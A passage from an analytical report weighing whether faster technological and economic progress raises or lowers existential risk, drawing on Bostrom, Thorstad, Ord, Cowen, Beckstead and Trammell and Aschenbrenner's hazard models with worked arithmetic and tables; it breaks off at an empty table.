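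Even so, a persistent risk of 20% per century would make speed matter much more than Bostrom thinks, because it works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. If most of the value lies in a later stage of civilisation, a fifty-year delay in reaching it loses about 11% of its expected value, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point justifies less than six years of delay (own arithmetic). Someone who expected the risk to stay that high would have to weigh speed against safety case by case.

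### The reply from a time of perils

Most defenders of Bostrom's conclusion reply that humanity is living through a time of perils, a limited period of high risk that will give way to lasting safety if we get through it. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous value of safety, provided the period is short and the later risk is very low.

Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming that risk stays at 20% per century during a perilous period and then drops to 0.1%. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human existence if the period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty, because humanity would almost certainly die out in one of the other perilous centuries. He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, spending heavily on staying alive makes sense. If it lasts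 a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

A result close to Bostrom's figure requires an extraordinarily low later risk. If the risk fell after two perilous centuries to one in ten million per century, reducing the risk now by one percentage point would be worth about 8 million years (own arithmetic). Delay also does far more harm during the perilous period than after it. An extra century of peril would lose a fifth of everything that would follow, while waiting a century once humanity is safe would lose almost nothing.

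Thorstad doubts that the danger will drop so far. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser and more united, but he calculates that joining a united world would make existential safety at most twenty times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people. He finds the argument that richer societies will spend more on safety more promising but still doubtful. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports from the same paper that settling other planets would protect humanity from some dangers but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI.

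Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils. One commenter on Harris's summary objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another, Wei Dai, argued that a civilisation that had already discovered all important technologies would face no more surprises and could build defences against every known threat. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some threat has no affordable defence. A third commenter said that expecting AI to remove nearly all risk forever was wishful thinking, and calculated that permanently halving a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

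These are guesses, but the expected-value calculation is very sensitive to them. If there is a 1% chance that humanity is in the favourable version of a time of perils, reducing risk by one percentage point is still worth 80,000 years of delay (own arithmetic). For the expected gain to fall to a few years, Thorstad's readers would have to be almost certain that no such safe period will come.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

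Some people refuse to let a small chance of an enormous future settle what we should do now. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that any sacrifice, however large, is worth making for any chance, however small, if the possible payoff is large enough.

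A rule that avoids fanaticism also has unattractive consequences. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before, but offers a far larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up preferring a tiny chance of a vast prize to the certain benefit. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, no matter how much larger the prize is. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible objections to their view, although they tentatively conclude that it fails.

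The objection is weaker the more the choice between speed and safety changes the risk. Cyclists wear helmets even though the chance of dying on a 35-mile ride is about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. A policy that lowered existential risk by one percentage point would achieve a reduction ten thousand times as large as that risk. A $10,000 donation from an individual might change existential risk by only one in ten billion, so it is much harder to defend without relying on tiny probabilities.

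Someone who disregards vast but unlikely futures must also disregard most of the lives lost to delay, since those lives belong to the same futures. They would then have to judge the speed of progress by its effects on people alive now and on the next few generations.

### Those who still favour speed

Cowen values the future as highly as Bostrom does and concludes that societies should maximise sustainable economic growth, subject to respect for human rights. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2019), he explains how small differences in growth rates compound. If the United States had grown by one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. With two extra percentage points of growth per year, a country would be three times as rich after 55.5 years as it would otherwise have been.

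Cowen and Bostrom differ mainly over how long humanity will last. In the interview with Wiblin, Cowen expected humanity to survive for centuries but not for 50,000 years. The Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a summary of one of his talks, reports his view that existential risk would matter far more than growth over extremely long timescales. If humanity had only 500 years left, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about five years of delay (own arithmetic), not counting any benefits of faster growth.

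Compound growth also has to stop eventually. An economy that grew by 2% a year for ten thousand years would become 10⁸⁶ times as large, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms (own arithmetic). Unless value can keep growing without more resources, in the long run a higher growth rate today only means reaching the limit sooner, which is a tiny benefit on a cosmic timescale.

Cowen told Wiblin that safety and growth mostly go together, because stronger neighbours conquer poor societies and a stagnant country cannot afford the science that might protect the world from an asteroid. Wiblin replied that this was an argument for enough growth to keep a society stable, but not necessarily for raising growth from 4% to 8% a year. Cowen answered that American growth, then 2.7%, was nowhere near fast enough to be destabilising.

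Effective accelerationists, a loose movement that formed online in 2022, go further. They regard the growth of intelligence and its use of energy as good in itself, and they generally trust competition more than regulation to guide that growth. But valuing growth does not by itself justify haste. If we replace lives with energy in Bostrom's calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 10 million years, because an extinct civilisation uses no energy.

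Accelerationists can still reach a different answer if they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Some would not mind if machines replaced humanity and spread through space, so they see less danger in developing AI quickly. Whether such a future would be good depends partly on whether the machines would have experiences and whether their lives would go well. Many accelerationists also believe that slowing down is dangerous, because a government powerful enough to hold back technology could use that power to oppress people. If they are right that faster progress gives humanity a better chance of a good future, Bostrom's argument favours speed.

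## Is it overall speed that matters, or which kinds of progress come first?

People who favour faster progress usually argue that science and technology have made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, so getting more of both sooner should be good for the future too. Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, agrees about the past but doesn't think the conclusion follows. Better technology makes people better off at the time and helps them invent more, which is enough to explain the gains of past centuries. But progress has to level off eventually, so its speed makes little difference to people living long afterwards. If the world of 1800 had magically turned into the world of 1900, the next hundred years would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a century sooner.

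Christiano concludes that the overall pace matters much less than the balance between progress that creates dangers and progress that removes them. Ord goes further in his 2024 paper for Forethought. He argues that it is uncertain whether faster progress makes the future better or worse, because advancing all progress by a year could do harm if it also brings humanity's end forward by a year.

### What happens at the end of the curve

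Suppose humanity has four years left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth year would have been worth 5. If a burst of progress puts everything one year ahead, humanity skips the year worth 1 and starts with the year worth 2. The total value then depends on whether the end date moves too (own arithmetic).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
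| One year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | none | 9 |

If the end date stays the same, humanity swaps an early year worth 1 for a late year worth 5, a gain of 4. If the end comes a year sooner, humanity loses the early year without gaining the late one, a net loss of 1. Nobody living through the first three years would notice anything wrong, because life in each of them would still be better than it would otherwise have been, and the whole loss falls in the fourth year.

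For a small shift of d years, Ord's chapter gives the change in total value as approximately:

- (v_end − v_now) × d if the end date is fixed
- −v_now × d if the end moves with progress

Here v_now is the value of a year at present, and v_end is the value of a year at the end. The approximation works well when value changes only slightly from year to year, unlike in the example. Neither formula contains the length of the future, so being a year ahead is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher value per year.

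The usual verdicts can be reversed under these formulas. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives would give v_now a negative value, and so would count skipping a year of it as a gain. And if humanity went through a long final decline as the stars went out, the extra year at the end might be worth less than the one skipped at the beginning. In that case, it would be best to be ahead of schedule only until civilisation reached its peak.

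A permanent acceleration has much larger effects. If humanity in the example moved at double speed, it would spend half a year at each level. The total would be 5 if the end came at the same level of progress and 18 if it came on the same date (own arithmetic). These effects grow with the length of the future. But Ord suspects that most apparent accelerations are advancements, because someone else would have caused them later. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the earliest farmers probably only brought it forward.

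### Which endings move with progress?

Forethought's paper sorts the possible endings into two groups.

| Endings with a fixed date | Endings that progress brings forward |
|---|---|
| The Sun burns out | Humanity destroys itself, for example in a nuclear war |
| A natural catastrophe strikes, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption | Civilisation uses up its resources too early |
| | Bureaucracy or decadence builds up until civilisation fails |

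Some of these could belong in either column. An asteroid impact has a fixed date only if humanity cannot deflect the asteroid, and progress might provide the means. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, suggests that faster progress could also make a society less likely to run out of resources, because some may be essential only until technology reaches a certain level.

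Ord does not estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he denies that he is arguing against progress. He argues that historians' evidence of rising living standards cannot settle whether progress is good overall, because it doesn't show whether the same progress has been shortening humanity's future. He thinks economists have overlooked this problem because many of their models assume that growth continues forever. In those models, progress can come sooner without anything being lost at the end, because there is no end. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

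If we don't know how humanity will end, we can weigh the two cases by their probabilities. Let q be the chance that the end date is fixed. The two formulas together imply that an advancement is good on average if q × v_end is greater than v_now. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, an advancement is good on average when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to save the case for progress.

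*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post, makes a similar reply. It argues that a civilisation that survives until something external ends it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so the futures with fixed end dates are also likely to be the most valuable. The post concedes that self-inflicted endings might be so much more likely that they outweigh this. If they were 15 times as likely as external ones, and the final years of the other futures were only ten times as good as today, an advancement would do harm on average (this report's arithmetic).

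If civilisation spanned billions of galaxies, v_end could be billions of times v_now, so even a tiny chance of a fixed end would favour advancing progress. But this argument relies on a small probability of an enormous payoff, and many people distrust such arguments. It also assumes that advancing progress doesn't affect the chance of getting that far. At Bostrom's exchange rate, a change in that chance would matter far more than arriving a year early.

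### Other replies on behalf of progress

Discounting the future gives the lost year almost no weight. If each year in the example counts for 20% less than the one before, the original future is worth 6.6, and the future that starts and ends a year sooner is worth 7.0 (own arithmetic). Over longer periods, much lower discount rates have the same effect. Ord accepts that discounting leaves an argument for progress, but he regards it as taking from the future to benefit the present. Few advocates of progress would want to defend it by arguing that people at the end of history hardly matter.

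Progress could also protect humanity from natural threats. Ord replies that natural risk is already very low and that progress seems to be creating larger dangers. But over a very long future, even a small reduction in risk could make up for the lost year. Beckstead cites an estimate that the chance of being hit by an asteroid 10 kilometres wide is one in a million per century. If such an impact would cause extinction and humanity could otherwise expect to last a billion years, having a complete defence one year sooner would add ten years to humanity's expected future (own arithmetic).

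This is still a weak reason to speed up everything. In a discussion of his essay, Christiano put the chance of natural disasters and encounters with aliens at less than 0.01% a year, and argued that people who worry about such threats should prepare for them directly. Reducing natural risk by 1% does about as much good in this respect as making all progress 1% faster, and is almost certainly cheaper. For example, astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids near Earth, which did not require speeding up progress in general.

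Another reply is that if a society stops advancing, its institutions may decay and its population shrink, leaving it less able to cope with any danger. Ord says his argument doesn't count against the claim that progress is better than stagnation. But, as Wiblin told Cowen, this kind of reply supports only enough growth to keep a society stable.

Progress studies is a movement that investigates what causes progress and how to get more of it. Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start it with a 2019 magazine article. Its members don't necessarily want to advance everything equally. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford compare it with effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and Collier remarks that both movements are very interested in how people can steer science and technology. If progress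 studies is about steering, Ord's objection to uniform advancement mostly doesn't apply to it, but its supporters then have to say which kinds of progress they want sooner.

### Arriving sooner or going somewhere else

Beckstead distinguishes between speeding up development, which moves the world along its existing path more quickly, and a trajectory change, which alters the path. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so he mainly brought its benefits forward. The framers of the United States Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote became hard to change once it was in force. Beckstead counts their work as a trajectory change, though nobody knows how much of its influence will survive into the far future.

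Like Bostrom, Beckstead thinks reducing existential risk probably does more good than speeding up development. But he doesn't conclude that only existential risk matters, because slightly better values or political traditions might make the whole future a millionth better, and this could be easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe.

*Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly and excludes preventing existential catastrophes. To count, a change must last an extremely long time, matter morally, and not be something that would have happened a little later anyway. Few inventions would meet that final condition on their own, but the order of two inventions might if a catastrophe happened between them.

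Speeding up development can itself change the trajectory if it affects risk. Beckstead illustrates this with a chain of invented numbers:

1. The chance of a war between major nuclear powers in the next century is 1%.
2. The chance that such a war leads to a large nuclear exchange is 1%.
3. The chance that the exchange causes extinction is 1%.
4. Passing through this period in 99 years instead of 100 reduces the chance of war by 1% of its value.

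Multiplying these together gives a one-in-100-million reduction in existential risk from advancing progress by one year. If humanity could last ten billion years, that reduction is worth 100 expected years of civilisation. He admits that someone else could make a similar calculation and find a loss of 100 years, but he thinks it unlikely that all such effects cancel out. So the main long-term effect of general progress may be its side effect on existential risk, which depends on the kind of progress.

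### Defences before dangers

Bostrom introduced the idea of differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural hazards or other technologies. Ord treats this as a special case of differential progress, which also includes moral and institutional progress. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a related point in 1994, arguing that humanity was in danger because its technology was advancing faster than its wisdom.

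Vaccines show how the order of progress could matter. A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that stays largely the same across diseases, so developers can respond to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence they put in. Suppose new tools will make it easy to design deadly pathogens in 2040, and a platform fast enough to stop any of them will be ready in 2050. Suppose also that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year between those dates. The table shows how various changes would affect the outcome, leaving out all other risks (own arithmetic).

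| Change | Easy pathogen design | Fast vaccines | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2050 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Everything comes 5 years sooner | 2035 | 2045 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Vaccines come 10 years sooner | 2040 | 2040 | 0 | 0% |
| Pathogen design comes 10 years later | 2050 | 2050 | 0 | 0% |
| Extra funding for all of biology | 2033 | 2045 | 12 | 11.3% |

Bringing every technology forward by the same amount of time makes the dangerous period start earlier but doesn't shorten it. Humanity is safer only if the gap between the pathogens and the vaccines shrinks, whether because the vaccines come sooner or because the pathogens come later. The last row shows how a policy that brings better vaccines sooner could still increase the danger. Faster progress throughout would also shorten the gap, which is one reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration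 can lower risk.

In practice, a fast platform makes a less clear-cut difference than in the example. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised a vaccine made with the mRNA platform that December. This was extremely fast by historical standards, but millions of people caught the virus in the meantime. The platform in the example would have to be much faster, and people would also have to manufacture and distribute the vaccines in time.

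Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turn Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and giving priority to three kinds that reduce it:

- safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, such as software that stops DNA-synthesis machines from making dangerous sequences
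- defensive technologies, which limit the harm that other technologies can do, such as vaccines and air filters
- substitutes, which provide similar benefits at lower risk, such as solar panels in place of coal-fired power stations

The principle is useful only if people can foresee roughly what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. They add that it may help to speed up a defence or a substitute even after a harmful technology has spread, as countries are doing with low-emission energy.

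Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant of effective accelerationism called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin shares its supporters' enthusiasm for technology and their fear of concentrated power, but doesn't think speeding up everything will produce a good outcome. He wants people to build technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, including protection against airborne disease, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

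Decentralisation matters to Buterin because some defences could be dangerous. A government might prevent engineered pandemics by watching every laboratory and every citizen, but it could use the same system to crush opposition. Clean indoor air protects people without giving anyone that power. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he conceded that defences might not be ready before very powerful AI arrives. He suggested holding developers and users legally liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power temporarily.

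### Can anyone tell which technologies are safe?

Many technologies are useful for both attack and defence. Research on how viruses evade the immune system helps people design better vaccines, but it could also help someone design a virus that defeats those vaccines. Even a purely defensive invention may make people feel safe enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

It is also hard to predict where research will lead. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who could have guessed that their work might produce large explosives but learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy cities. But at least one of them, Leo Szilard, foresaw a great deal. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission, and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His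 colleagues were mostly unconvinced. Someone may correctly predict a danger long before enough people believe it to act.

Fields of research also depend on one another. Ord expects a field that gets ahead of the rest to be held back until they catch up. Some advocates of progress claim more broadly that economic growth, peace and democracy strengthen one another, and that nobody can advance one for long without the others. But a defence may only need a temporary lead. In the vaccine example, a lead that disappeared after 2050 would still have prevented the catastrophe, provided the vaccines kept working.

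Real policies affect some technologies more than others, so they influence the order in which technologies arrive even if a society doesn't choose that order. Without a deliberate choice, the order will reflect what is profitable, prestigious or useful to armies, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the safest.

As Ord himself points out, the case for deliberately choosing which kinds of progress come first could also support slowing down much of science, technology and the economy, which is an uncomfortable consequence for those who favour it. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would do one unit of harm, and that advancing only the defensive part would do two units of good. Advancing the rest must then do three units of harm (own arithmetic, assuming the effects simply add up). How much the argument would support slowing down depends on what the rest contains.

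One way to deal with the uncertainty is to support improvements, such as better forecasting and cooperation between countries, that would probably help whichever technologies turn out to be dangerous. Christiano favours work that improves collective decision-making, and would rather help people understand where AI is heading than speed up its arrival. Beckstead also recommends improving education, science and political systems, because many important trajectory changes are impossible to predict. These improvements are less likely to backfire than a bet on one technology, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

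### Has anyone managed to change the order?

In 1939, Szilard tried to slow a dangerous line of nuclear research by asking physicists in New York and Paris not to publish results that would help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American scientists and journals organised a more effective system of secrecy in 1940. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme.

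*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) provides more systematic evidence that prices can steer research. It compares car-industry patents across 80 countries, separating "clean" patents, such as those for electric and hybrid vehicles, from "dirty" ones for internal combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including taxes, produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to stick with the kind they had worked on before, so an early push could have lasting effects.

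The car study is good evidence that governments can change the balance between two known technologies that compete for the same customers. It is weaker evidence that they could choose between inventions that don't exist yet, or stop a small group from pursuing a dangerous one. A tax can make petrol engines less profitable, but it wouldn't deter someone who wanted a weapon. Unlike Szilard's plan, speeding up defences doesn't require the cooperation of everyone who might develop the dangerous technology. One rich country could pay for a faster vaccine platform even if no other country helped.

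## Can faster progress lower the total risk?

In the vaccine example, bringing every technology forward by five years left the dangerous gap at ten years. Developing every technology twice as fast would shorten the gap to five years and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 9.5% to 4.9% (own arithmetic). Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a general model from this idea. The version they presented at an economics conference in January 2025 starts with technology alone, then adds safety policy, and finally considers the danger of the experiments that progress requires.

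### Less time at each dangerous level

Let A stand for the world's level of technology. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on this level, so we can write it as δ(A). A given level includes dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases, so the hazard may rise over one range of technology and fall over another. Technology keeps advancing, and humanity passes through every level once. Cumulative risk is then:

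X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, or how much A rises per year, and 1/Ȧ is the time humanity takes to advance by one unit of technology. The formula multiplies the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there and adds up the results, so doubling the speed across a range of levels halves what that range contributes to X.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5% a year throughout a dangerous range of technology and practically zero beyond it. If humanity takes 100 years to cross the range, X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If it takes 50 years, X is 0.25 and the chance is 78% (own arithmetic).

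An acceleration that improves humanity's chances could still look reckless at the time. If the hazard is rising with technology, moving faster makes next year more dangerous than it would have been. The benefit comes later, when humanity leaves the dangerous range of technology sooner. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides, someone who cared only about the next few years could therefore have good reason to slow down. A boom followed by a bust may also do harm, because humanity reaches more dangerous technology, falls back, and has to cross the same range again.

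If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is eventually certain. A permanent acceleration might still help. For example, suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by the same amount every year, the hazard falls so slowly that X is infinite. If it improves by the same percentage every year, X is finite and humanity may survive (own arithmetic).

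Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate from ever falling, so catastrophe becomes certain even if further progress would have made the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again, and after enough repetitions it would probably not survive.

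In this version of the model, accelerating all technology either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two weaknesses. The model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall, and it assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. If technology accelerates while safety policy still improves only with the passage of time, the acceleration can make catastrophe certain.

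### Why richer societies might buy more safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Giving up consumption can mean paying for services such as pandemic detection, but it can also mean banning a profitable and dangerous way of producing something. If x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard rate is:

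δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. α measures how quickly technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is larger than α. A society could then keep its old standard of living, put all its growth into safety and become safer. If β were no larger than α, society could survive only if consumption fell towards zero.

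Growth makes the planner more willing to pay for safety because richer people gain less from an extra purchase and have better lives to lose. A number called γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, giving up 1% of consumption hurts half as much once people are four times as rich (own arithmetic). If γ is 1, it hurts the same at any level of wealth, and if γ is below 1, it hurts more as people get richer. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports a value in that range.

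The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists call a pattern a Kuznets curve when something rises and then falls as a country grows richer, as some kinds of pollution do. In the simulation, the planner at first accepts every new technology without giving up anything, and the hazard rate grows by 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In year 75, roughly the present, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year. It peaks around year 100 at nearly 0.2% (own arithmetic), and then the planner begins to make sacrifices. Humanity's chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%.

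The simulated planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so risk falls even without any special concern for distant generations. But the fall requires very large sacrifices. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people keep shrinks by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years. People still get richer, by 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than this share shrinks. The hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year (own arithmetic from the model's formulas).

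Faster growth helps here because humanity spends less time at each level. It also makes the planner stricter in advance, because a better future is more worth protecting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be an enormous gain at Bostrom's exchange rate, but it is small compared with the other effects such a jump might have. A jump that made some later step, such as the launch of a powerful AI, more dangerous by just over one percentage point would cancel the gain (own arithmetic).

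Slow growth can make catastrophe certain, just as no growth does. With the simulation's values, this happens if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time, a path on which the percentage growth rate keeps falling (own arithmetic). The hazard would still fall each year, but too slowly for X to be finite.

History offers some support for the idea that humanity sacrifices more for safety as it advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research suggesting that 300 years ago hardly anyone had conceived of humanity destroying itself, so presumably nobody spent anything on preventing it. Ord estimates that by 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. That is roughly a millionth of the world's income (own arithmetic), although it excludes the cost of regulations and any spending aimed mainly at smaller disasters. A rise from nothing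 to a millionth is consistent with the model, but it is weak evidence about whether spending will eventually become large enough.

### What changed after the first draft

The argument began with *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a draft that Leopold Aschenbrenner presented in 2019. In his model, which he revised in 2020, society divides its workers and scientists between making consumer goods and making the world safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the basic idea: a larger economy faces more danger in any given year, but faster growth may mean fewer dangerous years before people are rich enough to prioritize safety.

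Aschenbrenner found that risk rises and then falls for moderate values of the model's parameters, but that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and research becomes much less productive over time. In the draft, growth came from a growing population, and risk depended on how much people produced. Harris reports Thorstad's objection that technology itself plausibly drives the worst risks.

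The later versions let technology raise the hazard directly and no longer need population growth. They also separate the benefit of crossing dangerous levels quickly from the benefit of getting rich, so someone who doubts that governments will behave like the planner can still accept the first, simpler argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner present both benefits in a 2024 working paper. In the December 2025 version, they criticise earlier studies for assuming that a world without progress would be perfectly safe, and they look for the growth rate that minimises risk. Up to that rate, faster growth makes humanity both richer and safer.

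### When the steps themselves are dangerous

Bostrom compares technological development to pulling balls out of an urn. Most are white and do good, but a black one would destroy humanity. Aschenbrenner's *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress) illustrates the danger with the first nuclear test. Some of the physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead after calculations showed this was extremely unlikely.

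Pulling out balls faster doesn't change how many of them are black. To see when speed does matter, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on how fast technology is moving:

δ = Ȧ^ζ × f(A)

Here f(A) is how dangerous the steps are at each level, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Dividing by Ȧ, as before, gives cumulative risk:

X = ∫ f(A) × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA

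At ζ = 1, speed doesn't affect the total, because doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time, as with the urn. When ζ is above 1, going faster increases the total. If X is 0.5 at the present speed and ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles X to 1, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 37%. When ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total. At ζ = 0.5, the same doubling would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 70% (own arithmetic).

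The value of ζ depends on how experiments affect one another. If each carries its own fixed risk, ζ is 1. It could be higher if people ran several experiments at once and had no time to learn from one before starting another. It could be lower if one precaution covered many experiments. The conference paper does not estimate ζ from data, which would be difficult because nobody can observe a series of existential catastrophes at different speeds.

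Safety policy also changes the threshold. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values of β and γ, this threshold is 5 (own arithmetic). Faster progress makes each moment more dangerous, so the planner adopts stricter policy, which protects against all the risks present at the time.

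Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this effect. Testing wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether it protects against accidents at one laboratory or a hundred, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. The higher threshold also applies only after the planner has started to act. In the simulation, the planner starts about 25 years from now, so the threshold today would be 1.

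### Finding the safest speed

Humanity probably faces both kinds of risk at once. Let v be the speed of progress relative to today's, s the hazard rate from existing dangers, and c the hazard rate from new steps at today's speed. If humanity would cross a dangerous range in T years at today's speed, it will cross it in T/v years. During the crossing, the total hazard rate is s + c × v^ζ, so:

X = T × (s/v + c × v^(ζ−1))

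The first term falls as speed increases. If ζ is 1 or less, the second term doesn't rise, and faster is always safer. If ζ is above 1, the second term rises and there is a safest speed in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

v* = [s / (c × (ζ − 1))]^(1/ζ)

The table shows two cases with a 100-year crossing and ζ = 2 (own arithmetic). In both, the two hazard rates add up to 0.5% a year at today's speed, and the cases differ only in how that total is split between the two rates.

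| Speed relative to today's | Survival if existing dangers add 0.1% and new steps 0.4% | Survival if existing dangers add 0.4% and new steps 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 61% | 20% |
| Half | 67% | 43% |
| Unchanged | 61% | 61% |
| Double | 43% | 67% |
| Four times | 20% | 61% |

Humanity does best at half today's speed if most of the risk comes from new steps, and at double today's speed if most of it comes from existing dangers. Two people who agree that the hazard is 0.5% a year could therefore disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

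The value of ζ matters just as much. At today's speed, a slight acceleration lowers the total risk if s exceeds c × (ζ − 1). Even if new steps are four times as dangerous as everything that already exists (c = 4s), slowing down lowers the total risk only if ζ is above 1.25. With that ratio and ζ = 1.1, the safest speed would be 2.3 times today's (own arithmetic).

The December 2025 paper reaches the same general conclusion, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is positive whenever there is any state risk. In the formula above, v* is zero only if s is zero. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but the safest rate could still be far below today's. If existing dangers added only 0.001% a year and new steps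 0.4%, with ζ = 2, the safest speed would be one-twentieth of today's (own arithmetic).

These formulas keep s and c constant throughout the crossing, but in reality they would change as technology advanced, and so would the safest speed. It might be best to hurry through a period in which many countries had dangerous weapons and no defences, and then slow down before a particularly risky experiment.

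### How dangerous is it to stand still?

*State vs. step risk*, a reference page on a forum, notes that natural dangers are typically state risks. These risks are very small. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) derived an upper limit of one chance in 870,000 a year from the long record of large natural catastrophes and how long other mammal species typically survive. A century's delay would add at most about one chance in 8,700 (own arithmetic).

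The danger from human activity is probably much greater, but nobody has a comparable record to measure it with. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the values in their simulation to give a present hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Riceissa, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's post, started from Ord's estimates for separate human-made dangers, which add up to about 19% over the next century. Riceissa then removed the dangers that would probably never appear if growth stopped now, mainly AI and unforeseen technologies, along with part of the risk from engineered pandemics. That left a risk of between 0.3% and 4%.

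Trammell replied that most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies not yet developed, so the present hazard rate must be much lower than the average for the century. He gave a purely illustrative figure of 1% per century. He guessed that most of this risk came from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, so stopping research might lower the rate only to 0.8%.

The table converts these figures to common units. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how long humanity would last on average if the hazard rate never changed.

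| Estimate | Risk per century | Hazard rate per year | Average time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
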